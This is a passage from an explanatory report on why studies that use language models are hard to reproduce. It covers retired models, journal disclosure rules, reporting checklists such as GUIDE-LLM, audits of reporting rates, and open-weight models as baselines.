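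Two of the five studies with a retired model still ran in part because they had also used other models, though one of them had done most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, a Codex model, and those can no longer be re-run. The other three are among the 13 that failed. Two of these also had errors in their code, and the third relied on an outside service that no longer existed. Restoring every retired model could therefore have rescued at most two of the 13, and only if the team had also repaired their code. More than five studies may have used a retired model, though, since a team that finds half the files missing has little reason to check whether the model still works.

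The five studies that ran gave very different results:

- In a study of translating code from Python into other programming languages, GPT-4 had succeeded 79.9% of the time. In the re-runs it succeeded about 46% to 55% of the time.
- A method of adding information about the code to the prompt still improved summaries of Java code slightly, but it now made summaries of Python and PHP worse.
- In a study of generating search patterns, 21 of the 26 reported values fell outside the range of the re-runs.
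- In a study of detecting security flaws, about two-thirds of the original values fell within the range.
- In a study of sorting the messages that software writes about its own activity, 25 of 32 values did.

The large differences are hard to explain. The translation study, for example, didn't report which snapshot of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. The original study may have used a version that was better at the task, or its reported figure may have been wrong.

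Angermeir and colleagues published their repaired code, but it won't help settle this now. They ran four of the five studies on gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on October 23, 2026. When the papers were about a year old, missing code was the bigger obstacle. Two years after publication, the few papers with working code have also lost their models.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, looked at how such faults have changed over time. They inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, and any published materials, for seven kinds of fault, but did not run the experiments. Only 13.3% of the papers had none. The share with missing or unusable code fell from 44% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, then rose to 31% in 2025. The share with missing version numbers for models, datasets or other software rose from 26%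 for papers up to 2023 to about 40% in 2024 and 2025.

The papers from 2024 and 2025 come mainly from three leading conferences, while the earlier ones include preprints and many papers from other journals and conferences. The improvement in code may therefore only reflect where the papers appeared. That wouldn't explain the missing version numbers, since one would expect leading conferences to be stricter. Without a version number, a later researcher can't check whether the model is still available.

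### When access ends for other reasons

A government can also cut off access to a model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of security partners, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the concern was a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It disagreed that this justified a recall but complied. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

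Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models. Fable 5 came back the next day. An interruption that short would only delay most studies. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the new safety filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, and that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. If a researcher had tested Fable 5 on programming tasks on June 10 and again on July 2, some of the July answers could have come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, so she could leave those answers out, but she couldn't get Fable 5's answers to the same requests.

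If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, the order could also have let an American team continue a study that a European team could not re-run.

Researchers in some fields face a lasting restriction on what they can ask chatbots. Dong and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI filter requests related to chemical and biological risks, and the filters can also block legitimate research. A toxicologist might therefore be unable to repeat a study even if the model is still available.

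Vendors also change the interface around a model. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature, so a script that requests answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 works only through an earlier version of the API. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI was due to shut down a feature that let users store prompts on its servers. After the shutdown, if a study's published code refers to a stored prompt by its identifier, nobody can run the code without the prompt's text.

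OpenAI is also phasing out its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's own data. Fine-tuned models disappear when their base model does, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to create new ones through the standard service. The most accurate model in the bandgap study by Venugopal and colleagues was a fine-tuned GPT model. Once it is gone, other researchers won't be able to rebuild it through that service.

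### What preserved weights do for researchers

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and named the loss of research on past models as one of the costs of retirement. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi welcomes the promise but points out that it depends on the company's survival, and suggests arranging for someone else to take the weights if Anthropic closes.

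Anthropic's promise doesn't include access to retired models. The company says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so it retires old ones to make room for new ones. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date.

Claude Opus 3 is the exception. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and on the API for anyone whose request it approves. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it makes no similar promise for other models. The audit by Wolfrath and colleagues includes 70 papers that used Opus 3 and 172 that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other researchers can probably still re-run at least the model part of the Opus 3 studies, but they can't do so for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet studies.

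Some researchers may have two other options. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. It doesn't list a price and asks developers to contact its sales team, but probably few university researchers could afford this. Cloud companies that run Claude models themselves, such as Amazon through its Bedrock service, set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may remain available there for a while.

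Preserving the weights also wouldn't be enough to repeat studies done in a chat window, such as the interview study, because the 2025 commitment doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the rest of the product.

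## What journals ask authors to report, and whether they do

After a vendor retires a model, readers of a study that used it depend on what the authors recorded about the model. Most journals now have rules on AI, but the most common one is about whether a chatbot helped write the paper, not how the research used one.

Suppose the nurse researcher uses a chatbot to label her excerpts, and again to improve the English in her introduction. A disclosure rule requires her to mention the help with her English, while a methods rule requires her to describe the labelling in enough detail for others to follow it. Only the methods rule matters much for replication, because the help with her English doesn't affect her figure of 38%, and nobody can check that figure properly without knowing how the chatbot labelled the excerpts.

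### Disclosure rules and methods rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Its section *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* recommends that people who use AI to prepare, edit or review a manuscript disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. The sentence "We used ChatGPT to label the interviews" would cover both. The section does not call for a version, a date or the prompts.

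The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and *JCI Insight* now require every paper they publish to include a statement of which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*).

Large publishers tend to have both types of rule. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* provides a template for declaring AI help with writing, with blanks for the tool and the reason. For AI used in the research itself, authors must describe the use "in a reproducible manner" in the methods section, including the tool's name, version and developer. Those three details are not enough to reproduce the research, though, because an author could supply all of them without mentioning the system prompt, which had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts in Guo's experiment.

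Taylor & Francis's more detailed guidance, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in your research and manuscript preparations*, requires authors to give full methodological details, state the tool's name and version, and keep records of their prompts. Authors must show these records to the journal if it asks, but they don't have to show them to readers who want to repeat the study.

PLOS, a non-profit publisher, has a single rule covering AI use in both writing and research. According to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, authors must name the tools, describe how they used them and explain how they judged whether the output was valid. The last requirement is useful for a study like the nurse researcher's, because she would have to say whether anyone checked the labels. PLOS revised its AI policy in 2026 to clarify what authors must disclose, and PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial about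 the changes on December 2. However, PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* lists only one of its journals, *PLOS Computational Biology*, as requiring authors to share code. The others encourage it.

The most specific rules on reporting methods come from smaller journals. PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires the full prompt behind any AI-generated result, with the time and date of the query, in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the science communication journal JCOM, also requires prompts, among other details. Among the larger publishers, Frontiers asks for prompts in the supplementary material, according to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*, while BMJ only asks authors to consider adding a summary of the input and output.

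| Policy | Version of the tool | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Not requested | Not requested |
| Elsevier, for AI used in research | In the paper | Not on the list of details |
| Taylor & Francis | In the submission | Authors keep them and show the journal on request |
| JCOM | Given at submission | Given at submission |
| PJOHNS | In the paper | In the paper, with time and date |

Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, reports that almost all journals require authors to disclose AI help with writing, but compliance seems poor. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare their manuscripts. By contrast, Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite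 a detection rate for AI-generated text of nearly 90% in orthopaedic papers.

Those two figures come from different sets of papers, and some of the gap reflects uses of AI that authors don't have to disclose. According to Manusights, Elsevier exempts basic grammar checks, and PLOS exempts language improvements in general. Matsubara adds that authors may worry that disclosing AI use will make editors think less of their paper. A journal that can't get authors to write one sentence about using AI in their writing will probably find it harder to get a full account of their methods.

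### What the checklists for methods contain

Researchers have responded with checklists for studies that use a language model for part of the work. GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues for the behavioural and social sciences, best fits the interview study.

A core team of ten drafted 29 candidate items. In autumn 2025, 68 researchers scored each one from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The team then dropped an item on environmental impact and merged or reworded others. Eighty researchers voted yes or no on the remaining 22 items in a round that ended in March 2026. To pass, an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes, or at least 54. The table gives ten of the results, with percentages converted to votes.

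| Item | Votes in favour, out of 80 | Place in GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, exact version and date of access | 80 | One of the 14 |
| Exact prompts | 79 | One of the 14 |
| Settings such as temperature, and number of runs | 75 | One of the 14 |
| Whether people checked the output | 68 | One of the 14 |
| Code used to send requests to the model | 68 | One of the 14 |
| Whether the product had memory of earlier sessions | 63 | One of the 14 |
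| Conversation transcripts | 53 | Optional |
| Reasons for choosing the model | 43 | Optional |
| Comparison with other models or methods | 39 | Optional |
| Reasons for the design of the prompts | 29 | Optional |

Transcripts missed the threshold by one vote. The ballot had no option to abstain, and if one of the 27 opponents had abstained, 53 votes out of 79 would have been enough.

Several panel members told the team informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because those items don't apply to every study. That is sensible for a minimum standard, but it means researchers can complete all 14 items without publishing the chatbot's answers in full or checking whether another model leads to the same conclusion. Those are two of the things a reader would most want once the vendor has retired the model.

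The eight guidelines for software engineering by Baltes and colleagues cover both, with one on session traces, meaning logs of the interactions and of what the software did while it ran, and another on adding an open model as a baseline. The difference may come from how the two groups worked. The 22 software engineering researchers discussed the text in regular meetings instead of voting on each item, and each had to confirm that they stood behind every recommendation.

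They also aimed to be comprehensive. To keep the result practical, they use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and which one applies depends on the type of study. They distinguish seven types, including studies where a model labels data, rates the quality of something, or stands in for human participants. For each recommendation, they state whether the information belongs in the paper or can go into supplementary files.

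Navarro and co-authors ask for less detail in their guidelines for research on human-computer interaction. They would let authors disclose only the prompts central to their claims, an approach that Baltes and colleagues contrast with their own. Disclosing fewer prompts saves space, but it leaves authors to decide which ones readers need.

Medicine has several checklists, each for a different kind of study:

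- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop, fine-tune or evaluate language models for healthcare. As Feuerriegel and colleagues describe it, authors report the exact medical task, the patients, the model version and how people oversee the model.
- CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies that test chatbots' health advice, like the one on braces and aligners by Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan.
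- MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short list of minimum items for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare.

None of them was written for randomised trials. The standard for those is CONSORT-AI, which dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* that CONSORT-AI has no items for the system prompt, for settings such as temperature, or for whether the researchers used a chat window or an API.

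### A plan for after retirement

The checklists above tell authors to describe the model as it was during the study. Dong and colleagues want authors to look ahead as well. They propose a longer checklist, with four items specifically for hosted models:

- the platform and route of access, and whether the model had memory, web search or tools
- whether the vendor still serves the version, and its retirement date if there is one
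- a plan for replication after retirement
- the number of requests, the amount of text and the approximate cost

Authors can satisfy the third item by publishing the model's raw outputs, by naming an open-weight substitute and reporting how well it does on the same task, or by stating that exact replication will be impossible.

Dong and colleagues compared their checklist with GUIDE-LLM and with the forms that authors complete for the ACL conferences on language processing and the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and AAAI. The table shows some of the items and how far each form covers them.

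| Item | GUIDE-LLM | ACL | NeurIPS | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Date of access | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prompts | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Temperature and similar settings | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Number of runs and variation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform and route of access | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
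| Retirement date | No | No | No | No |
| Plan for after retirement | No | No | No | No |

The conference forms cover repeated runs well, which matter for any machine learning experiment, but they cover details specific to hosted models poorly. For example, none of them includes the date of access.

None of the 29 candidate items put to the GUIDE-LLM panel covered plans for a model's retirement, so the panel never rejected the idea. Panelists suggested few new items in the first round, and the team adopted none of them. The closest item was the one on transcripts.

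Authors have to complete the conference forms to submit a paper, but journal policies are looser. Taylor & Francis tells authors to follow reporting guidelines where they apply. Its examples include CONSORT-AI and GAMER, a 2025 statement on generative AI in medical research. JournalMetrics presents GAMER as a remedy for papers that disclose AI use properly but give no reproducible detail. GUIDE-LLM, TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM aren't among the examples, though the list ends with "etc." Elsevier names no checklist in its rule for research methods. An author who submits the interview study to either publisher could therefore reasonably conclude that GUIDE-LLM is optional.

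### How often authors give the details

Dong and colleagues found 56,359 mentions of closed models in language-processing papers, and only 7,909 of those mentions (14.0%) included an exact snapshot. In nearly a third, the name was too vague to match with any dated version, even roughly. The count covers only the papers themselves, so a snapshot that appears only in the published code counts as missing.

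Vendors' secrecy explains some of these omissions, since a chat window doesn't show which snapshot of the model is in use. But authors also leave out public information. Papers didn't state the model's size in 19% of the mentions of open-weight models, although Llama, for example, comes in sizes that perform very differently.

Results are similar in medicine. Ko and colleagues examined 74 reports of randomised trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. All but one of the trials used a language model. Only 17 reports (23.0%) fully met CONSORT-AI's item on the version of the AI system, and 20 (27.0%) gave the system prompt.

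Ko and colleagues split the item into several questions, and the 23.0% includes only reports that answered every one that applied. Authors had to state the version, whether earlier supporting studies had used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial. A report that named an exact snapshot but left out the rest counted as partial, so the other 77% did not necessarily fail to name a version.

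It matters whether the chatbot's version changed during a study. Suppose a trial compares a chatbot meant to help people sleep with a leaflet, and the vendor replaces the model halfway through. If the old model improves sleep scores by 10 points and the new one by 2, the trial will report an improvement of about 6 points, which is not the effect of either model.

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies that compared a language model's advice with that of cancer specialists, mostly in their joint meetings about patients. Only three studies fully reported settings such as temperature. Reporting matters because a model may answer the same query differently when asked again, and only nine studies tested whether it did. In one of them, with 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, while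 Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fully consistent in a study of head and neck cancer.

| What authors reported or did | Papers examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All settings, such as temperature | Tumour-board studies | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| Exact snapshot | Mentions of closed models in language-processing papers | 7,909 of 56,359 (14%) |
| Version, including any change during the trial | Reports of randomised trials | 17 of 74 (23%) |
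| System prompt | Reports of randomised trials | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| Repeated the same query | Tumour-board studies | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| How others can get access to the AI or its code | Reports of randomised trials | 31 of 74 (42%) |
| Prompts, exactly or in enough detail to repeat | Tumour-board studies | 23 of 31 (74%) |

These shares aren't strictly comparable because each team used its own criteria, and Konzmann and colleagues call their ratings exploratory. But prompts stand out because authors write them and can easily copy them into an appendix. Temperature and version are often hidden unless the author uses an API.

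If that were the whole explanation, trials that built their own system on top of a model should have reported the version more often than trials that used an ordinary chatbot, but Ko and colleagues found no significant difference. They also found none between trials from different years, although only ten of the 74 reports appeared before 2025, too few to show much of a trend.

### Would stricter rules help?

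Ko and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why a paper omits a detail. The authors may not know that they should report it, in which case journals need to publicise and enforce the existing rule. The rule may fit the technology badly and need rewriting. Or there may be no rule about the detail, as with system prompts in CONSORT-AI, in which case somebody has to add one.

The nine trial reports that stated they followed CONSORT-AI met 64.0% of the items that applied to them, compared with 46.6% for the other 65. The difference was clearest for the items on how people worked with the AI and on access to the AI or its code. It wasn't significant for the item on which version of the AI was used.

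This is weak evidence in both directions. Authors who choose to follow a guideline are probably more careful to begin with, so the guideline may not have caused the higher score. And with only nine such reports, a real improvement in reporting versions could easily have gone unnoticed. Given 17 full answers among all 74 reports, at least five of the nine would have had to give full answers for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

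Of the 74 reports, 46 named no reporting guideline. One named both TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM.

Both groups that wrote checklists worry about how they will be used. Feuerriegel and colleagues halved their list partly because of research suggesting that long checklists encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. Dong and colleagues fear that reviewers will use the cost item against researchers with little money, and want reviewers to use the list only to check what a paper reports, never as grounds for rejection. Michaelov and colleagues, by contrast, would let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model without addressing the risks.

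Authors can record the chatbot's version, the date of access and their prompts in a few minutes, whatever their university's budget. An editor could refuse to send a paper to reviewers until it includes these details. Comparing the results with a second model's takes more time and money, so it makes sense to decide case by case whether a study needs it.

### What a complete report can do

Even perfect reporting can't make a withdrawn model available again, or stop an available one from behaving differently later, as GPT-4.1 did in Facchini's repeated audit. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe reporting settings as a necessary first step that doesn't guarantee reproducibility.

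In such cases, readers can tell from the report when they shouldn't expect the same result. A colleague who gets 29% where the nurse researcher got 38% has less reason to suspect her of a mistake if the colleague can see that they used different models.

The better argument for reporting is that other remedies depend on it. Angermeir and colleagues got much lower scores than the original study of code translation, but they couldn't tell whether the published figure was wrong because the paper hadn't named its GPT-4 snapshot. If they had known the version, they could have tested it while OpenAI still served it.

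Liu's report of the experiment named the intermediary that passed the requests on to OpenAI. Without that detail, readers would have had little reason to doubt the claim of an unannounced change to GPT-4o.

If a paper gives the model's retirement date, readers also know how long they have to re-run the study. Dong and colleagues illustrate their checklist with an invented study whose authors looked up the shutdown date of their GPT-4o snapshot on August 2, 2026, and found it was October 23. Anyone who read the paper that day would have known they had 82 days to repeat the work.

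Their item on replication after a model is retired has a loophole, though. Authors can publish the outputs or test an open-weight substitute, which gives later researchers something to work with, or they can state that exact replication will be impossible, which gives those researchers only a warning. The statement is by far the least work, so if journals adopt the item as it stands, many authors will probably choose it. Journals could avoid this by accepting the statement only from authors who explain why they can do neither of the others, for instance because the outputs would identify patients.

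The nurse researcher could complete most of GUIDE-LLM in an afternoon. She has her instructions and her codebook, she knows whether memory was on, and she can describe how she checked the labels. She can't report the exact model version, the one item that all 80 panel members voted for, because her chat window showed a product name and she can't find out which snapshot answered her in February. Feuerriegel and colleagues let authors explain why they have left an item blank, so she can report the displayed name, the dates and that the exact version was hidden from her. If she had read the checklist before she started, she could have used the API and recorded the snapshot.

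## Whether open-weight models solve the problem

If the nurse researcher had labelled her excerpts with an open-weight model, she could name the exact version, because she would have the file. Nobody could update or withdraw the copy on her disk. If she ran it herself, no vendor would add a system prompt, filter, memory or router between her excerpts and the model. The interviews would also stay on her computer, which matters when people are talking about their employers.

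These advantages help only if she can run a good enough model, and if its labels support the same conclusions.

### What to archive

A link to a model's download page isn't enough, because the developer can replace the files or take them down, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. They advise authors to record when and where they downloaded a model and, if possible, to keep a copy. Most sites that store models belong to companies. Stoltz and colleagues list Hugging Face, Google's Kaggle, Microsoft's GitHub and Alibaba's ModelScope, among others. They suggest two non-profit alternatives, Codeberg and Zenodo, the latter run by the physics laboratory CERN. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend giving the archived version a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for journal articles, because repositories can change after a paper comes out.

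The weights are of little use without the following:

| Item | Why a later researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| Checksum of the weights | Confirms that a copy from somewhere else is the same file |
| Tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens | A different split gives the model a different input |
| Code that ran the model, with software versions | Default settings and the order of calculations can differ between versions |
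| Numerical precision | A copy with rounded weights can give different answers |
| Hardware | The same calculation can round differently on another chip |
| Licence | Determines whether the researcher may pass the copy on |

Open weights would have solved the problem of retired models in the studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to re-run, but not the problem of missing or unclear version numbers for other software, which was about as common.

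Many people hold copies of a popular model such as Llama, so publishing the file's checksum matters more than archiving a copy with the paper. A researcher who fine-tunes Llama may have the only copy of the result, but can deposit it if the licence allows. The fine-tuned GPT model in the bandgap study will disappear with its base model.

A complete archive doesn't guarantee identical answers, because even local models sometimes vary between runs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that small differences in settings and computing environment affect results from open models too.

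### How big the files are, and who can run them

The size of a model's file follows from a simple sum:

**file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

The parameters are essentially the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file to a half or a quarter of its size.

| Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each | Who can run it |
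|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Anyone with a good laptop or one graphics card |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | A department with its own server |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | A large computing centre or company |

*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) puts the memory needed to load Qwen-8B at about 8 GB, which matches one byte per parameter. Processing text takes additional memory.

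Storing a model is much easier than running it. Even the trillion-parameter model fits on a single large hard drive, but running it at a reasonable speed requires holding its weights in the memory of graphics chips. Data-centre chips commonly have 80 GB of memory. At 2 bytes per weight, the trillion-parameter model's weights alone would fill 25 of them, compared with two for the 70-billion model. A university library could keep a model today that its researchers can't run until hardware gets cheaper.

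If each parameter were rounded to half a byte, the trillion-parameter model would fit on seven chips. But the rounded model may label some texts differently from the original, so researchers who use it should archive the rounded version.

Researchers who label text may not need the largest models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that models with 70 billion parameters or more were difficult and expensive to run locally, and that the extra size often didn't improve the labels. They suggest models with 20 to 40 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, takes up 62 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and fits on one 80 GB chip.

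Some institutions lack the computers to run open-weight models. In the audit of language-processing papers by Dong and colleagues, the most common open models by far had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each year since 2023, countries with a 10-percentage-point higher share of papers using open-weight models had a 20–33% higher GDP per capita. The link with GDP was weakest for closed models, probably because researchers can use a paid API without investing in local computers. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a strict rule in favour of open models would most burden researchers in poorer countries.

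### Renting the machine or renting the model

A researcher without the hardware can rent a machine and put her own copy of the weights on it. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, a suitable machine often costs between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. At those rates, five hours of labelling would cost at most $7.50. She still chooses the weights file, the precision and the software, and can archive all three.

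It's simpler to use a company that already hosts the model, but then the company controls how the model runs. It may also change or withdraw the model, although Michaelov and colleagues write that such services "all resolve the versioning problem". When outsiders monitored hosted models for four months, most of the changes they suspected were in open-weight models. The host that Sarkar used soon withdrew half of the tested models.

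Researchers who lose access to a hosted open-weight model can recover more easily than users of a closed one, because they can move to another host or download the weights. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights allows other organisations to host the model. A researcher who rents access should therefore save the checksum of the published weights and run a sample of her texts on her own copy to check whether the host's answers match.

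### Weights without training data

The weights don't reveal what text a model learned from. Baltes and colleagues explain that, under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source model must also come with its code and enough information about the training data for others to build a substantially equivalent one. Many developers who call their models open don't meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the required information about the data.

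A few projects publish their training data and code as well as their model weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. A public consortium in Switzerland has also released a national model with its data and training code. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

Training data matter most when a researcher tests a model on published material. Suppose a political scientist has 50,000 speeches and tests a model on 500 of them whose expert labels have been online for years. If the labels were in the training data, the model might get 95% of the 500 right partly by recalling them, and do much worse on the rest. She can search OLMo's training data for those labels, but not Llama's. The nurse researcher has less to worry about because her interviews are unpublished.

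Fully open models can perform worse than others. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used eight language models to re-grade essays from a published trial, and the fully open Olmo-3-7B gave the result furthest from the human graders'. But it is a small model, and its size may explain the gap more than its openness does.

### When the product is the subject

An open model is the wrong choice for studying the answers ChatGPT gives its users. Even GPT-4o behaved differently through the API than in the chat window, and researchers would learn still less about ChatGPT from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

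Testing only proprietary models can also mislead researchers. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) warns that researchers can't learn how agreeable AI models are in general by testing only GPT-5.2, because developers build their models in many different ways. Claims about language models as a whole need evidence from both open-weight and proprietary models.

### How far open models lag behind

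*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open and closed models on December 3, 2026, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, it found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

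Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because some open models have trained on material close to the public tests. If so, their public scores overstate how well they would do on a researcher's unpublished data.

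Raschka's three-month lag applies to the leading open models, which most universities can't run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and would take up 5,600 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. A three-month lag may not matter to a researcher who would have been content with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but she still needs to know how a model she can run compares with a closed one on her own task.

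Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested this on three published political science datasets with expert labels. They used the closed models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-mini and the open-weight models Gemma, Llama and Mistral, each with and without worked examples in the prompt, which made ten set-ups:

- For deciding whether campaign advertisements were attacks, Gemma was best, ahead of both GPT models.
- For deciding whether articles conveyed a political threat, GPT-5.5 with examples was best.
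- For spotting uncivil tweets by American legislators, GPT-5.5-mini with examples was best, but open models took the next four places, and the larger GPT-5.5 did not reach the top five.

The same GPT-5.5-mini mislabelled 48% of the tweets when its prompt had no examples, the worst result of the ten. On that task, the prompt mattered more than whether the model was open.

In Yang and Wang's test with the essays, grades from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correlated best with those of the human graders. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera often got better labels from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older open model, after training it on hand-labelled texts. This training can require labelling thousands of texts.

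### Whether the conclusion survives a change of model

Researchers can't choose between an open and a closed model by accuracy alone, because more accurate labels can lead to a worse estimate. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which software labels patient notes for side effects. When the labels were 85% accurate and the mistakes were random, the estimated effect of the drug was 0.62, compared with a true value of 1. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy, whose mistakes fell mostly on one group of patients, gave estimates further from the true value, at 0.37 and 1.43.

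Both teams also re-ran the statistics of published studies with labels from a mixture of open and closed models:

| Question in the published study | Result with labels from language models |
|---|---|
| Did literacy lessons improve children's essays? | Yes with all eight models, but the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, against 0.44 with human graders |
| Does Russian state television credit officials with good economic news? | Yes with some models; with others, it seemed to blame them for bad news |
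| Which American party's tweets are more uncivil? | The Republicans' with all ten set-ups; the opposite with human labels |
| How has the share of articles conveying a threat changed over the years? | GPT-5.5 matched the human result, Llama and Mistral overstated the change, and GPT-5.5-mini understated it |
| How is incumbency related to attack advertising? | The best open and closed models matched the human result; others overstated the link |

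Changing the model often left the direction of a finding the same but usually changed its size. The estimated benefit of the literacy lessons was significant with every model but varied widely between them. A school weighing the benefit against the cost could decide differently depending on which model did the grading.

The result for the tweets is more worrying. A researcher who used GPT-5.5 and then checked the finding with Gemma would have found both times that Republicans were more uncivil, which the expert labels contradict.

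This can happen because language models tend to make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took the tweets that at least one model got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. This share would be about 0.13 if the models' mistakes were unrelated, but it averaged 0.52 among the five best set-ups.

Suppose two models each mislabel 20% of texts when classifying them as civil or uncivil. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of the texts and both right on 64%, so about 6% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. With an overlap of 0.52, both would be wrong on 13.7% and both right on 73.7%, so about 16% of the agreed labels would be wrong, only slightly better than the 20% error rate of one model alone.

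Some evidence points the other way. Baltes and colleagues cite a study by Ahmed and co-authors that tried six models on ten labelling tasks in software engineering. The more the models agreed with one another on a task, the more they tended to agree with people. On some tasks three models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but on others the models agreed poorly with the humans.

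### An open model beside the closed one

Baltes and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that studies using a closed model also include an open baseline, report how often the two agree, and publish enough for others to re-run the open part. They accept that this may be impractical when participants would have to do every task twice. They say reviewers should judge whether the baseline serves its purpose rather than how well it scores.

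In the nurse study, the closed assistant marked "workload" in 51% of the leavers' excerpts and 25% of the stayers', or 38% overall. Suppose the researcher also runs the excerpts through Gemma 4 on a rented machine and gets 44% and 21%. Leavers still mention workload about twice as often, so that finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's model, and anyone with the excerpts and the archived files can check it again in ten years. But the overall share falls to 32.5%, so her claim that more than a third of excerpts mention workload depends on which model she uses.

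If Gemma had instead given 36% and 33%, she would know that her main finding was in doubt, but she would have to read the excerpts to find out which model was right.

An open baseline protects a study against the loss of its closed model and can reveal when a finding depends on one vendor. It gives little protection against mistakes that both models make. To detect those, the study needs a random sample of hand labels, which the researcher can also use to correct the estimate by the method of Egami and colleagues. In the study of tweets, this correction brought the estimates from every set-up to within about 0.02 of the result from the full set of expert labels, including estimates that had been in the wrong direction.

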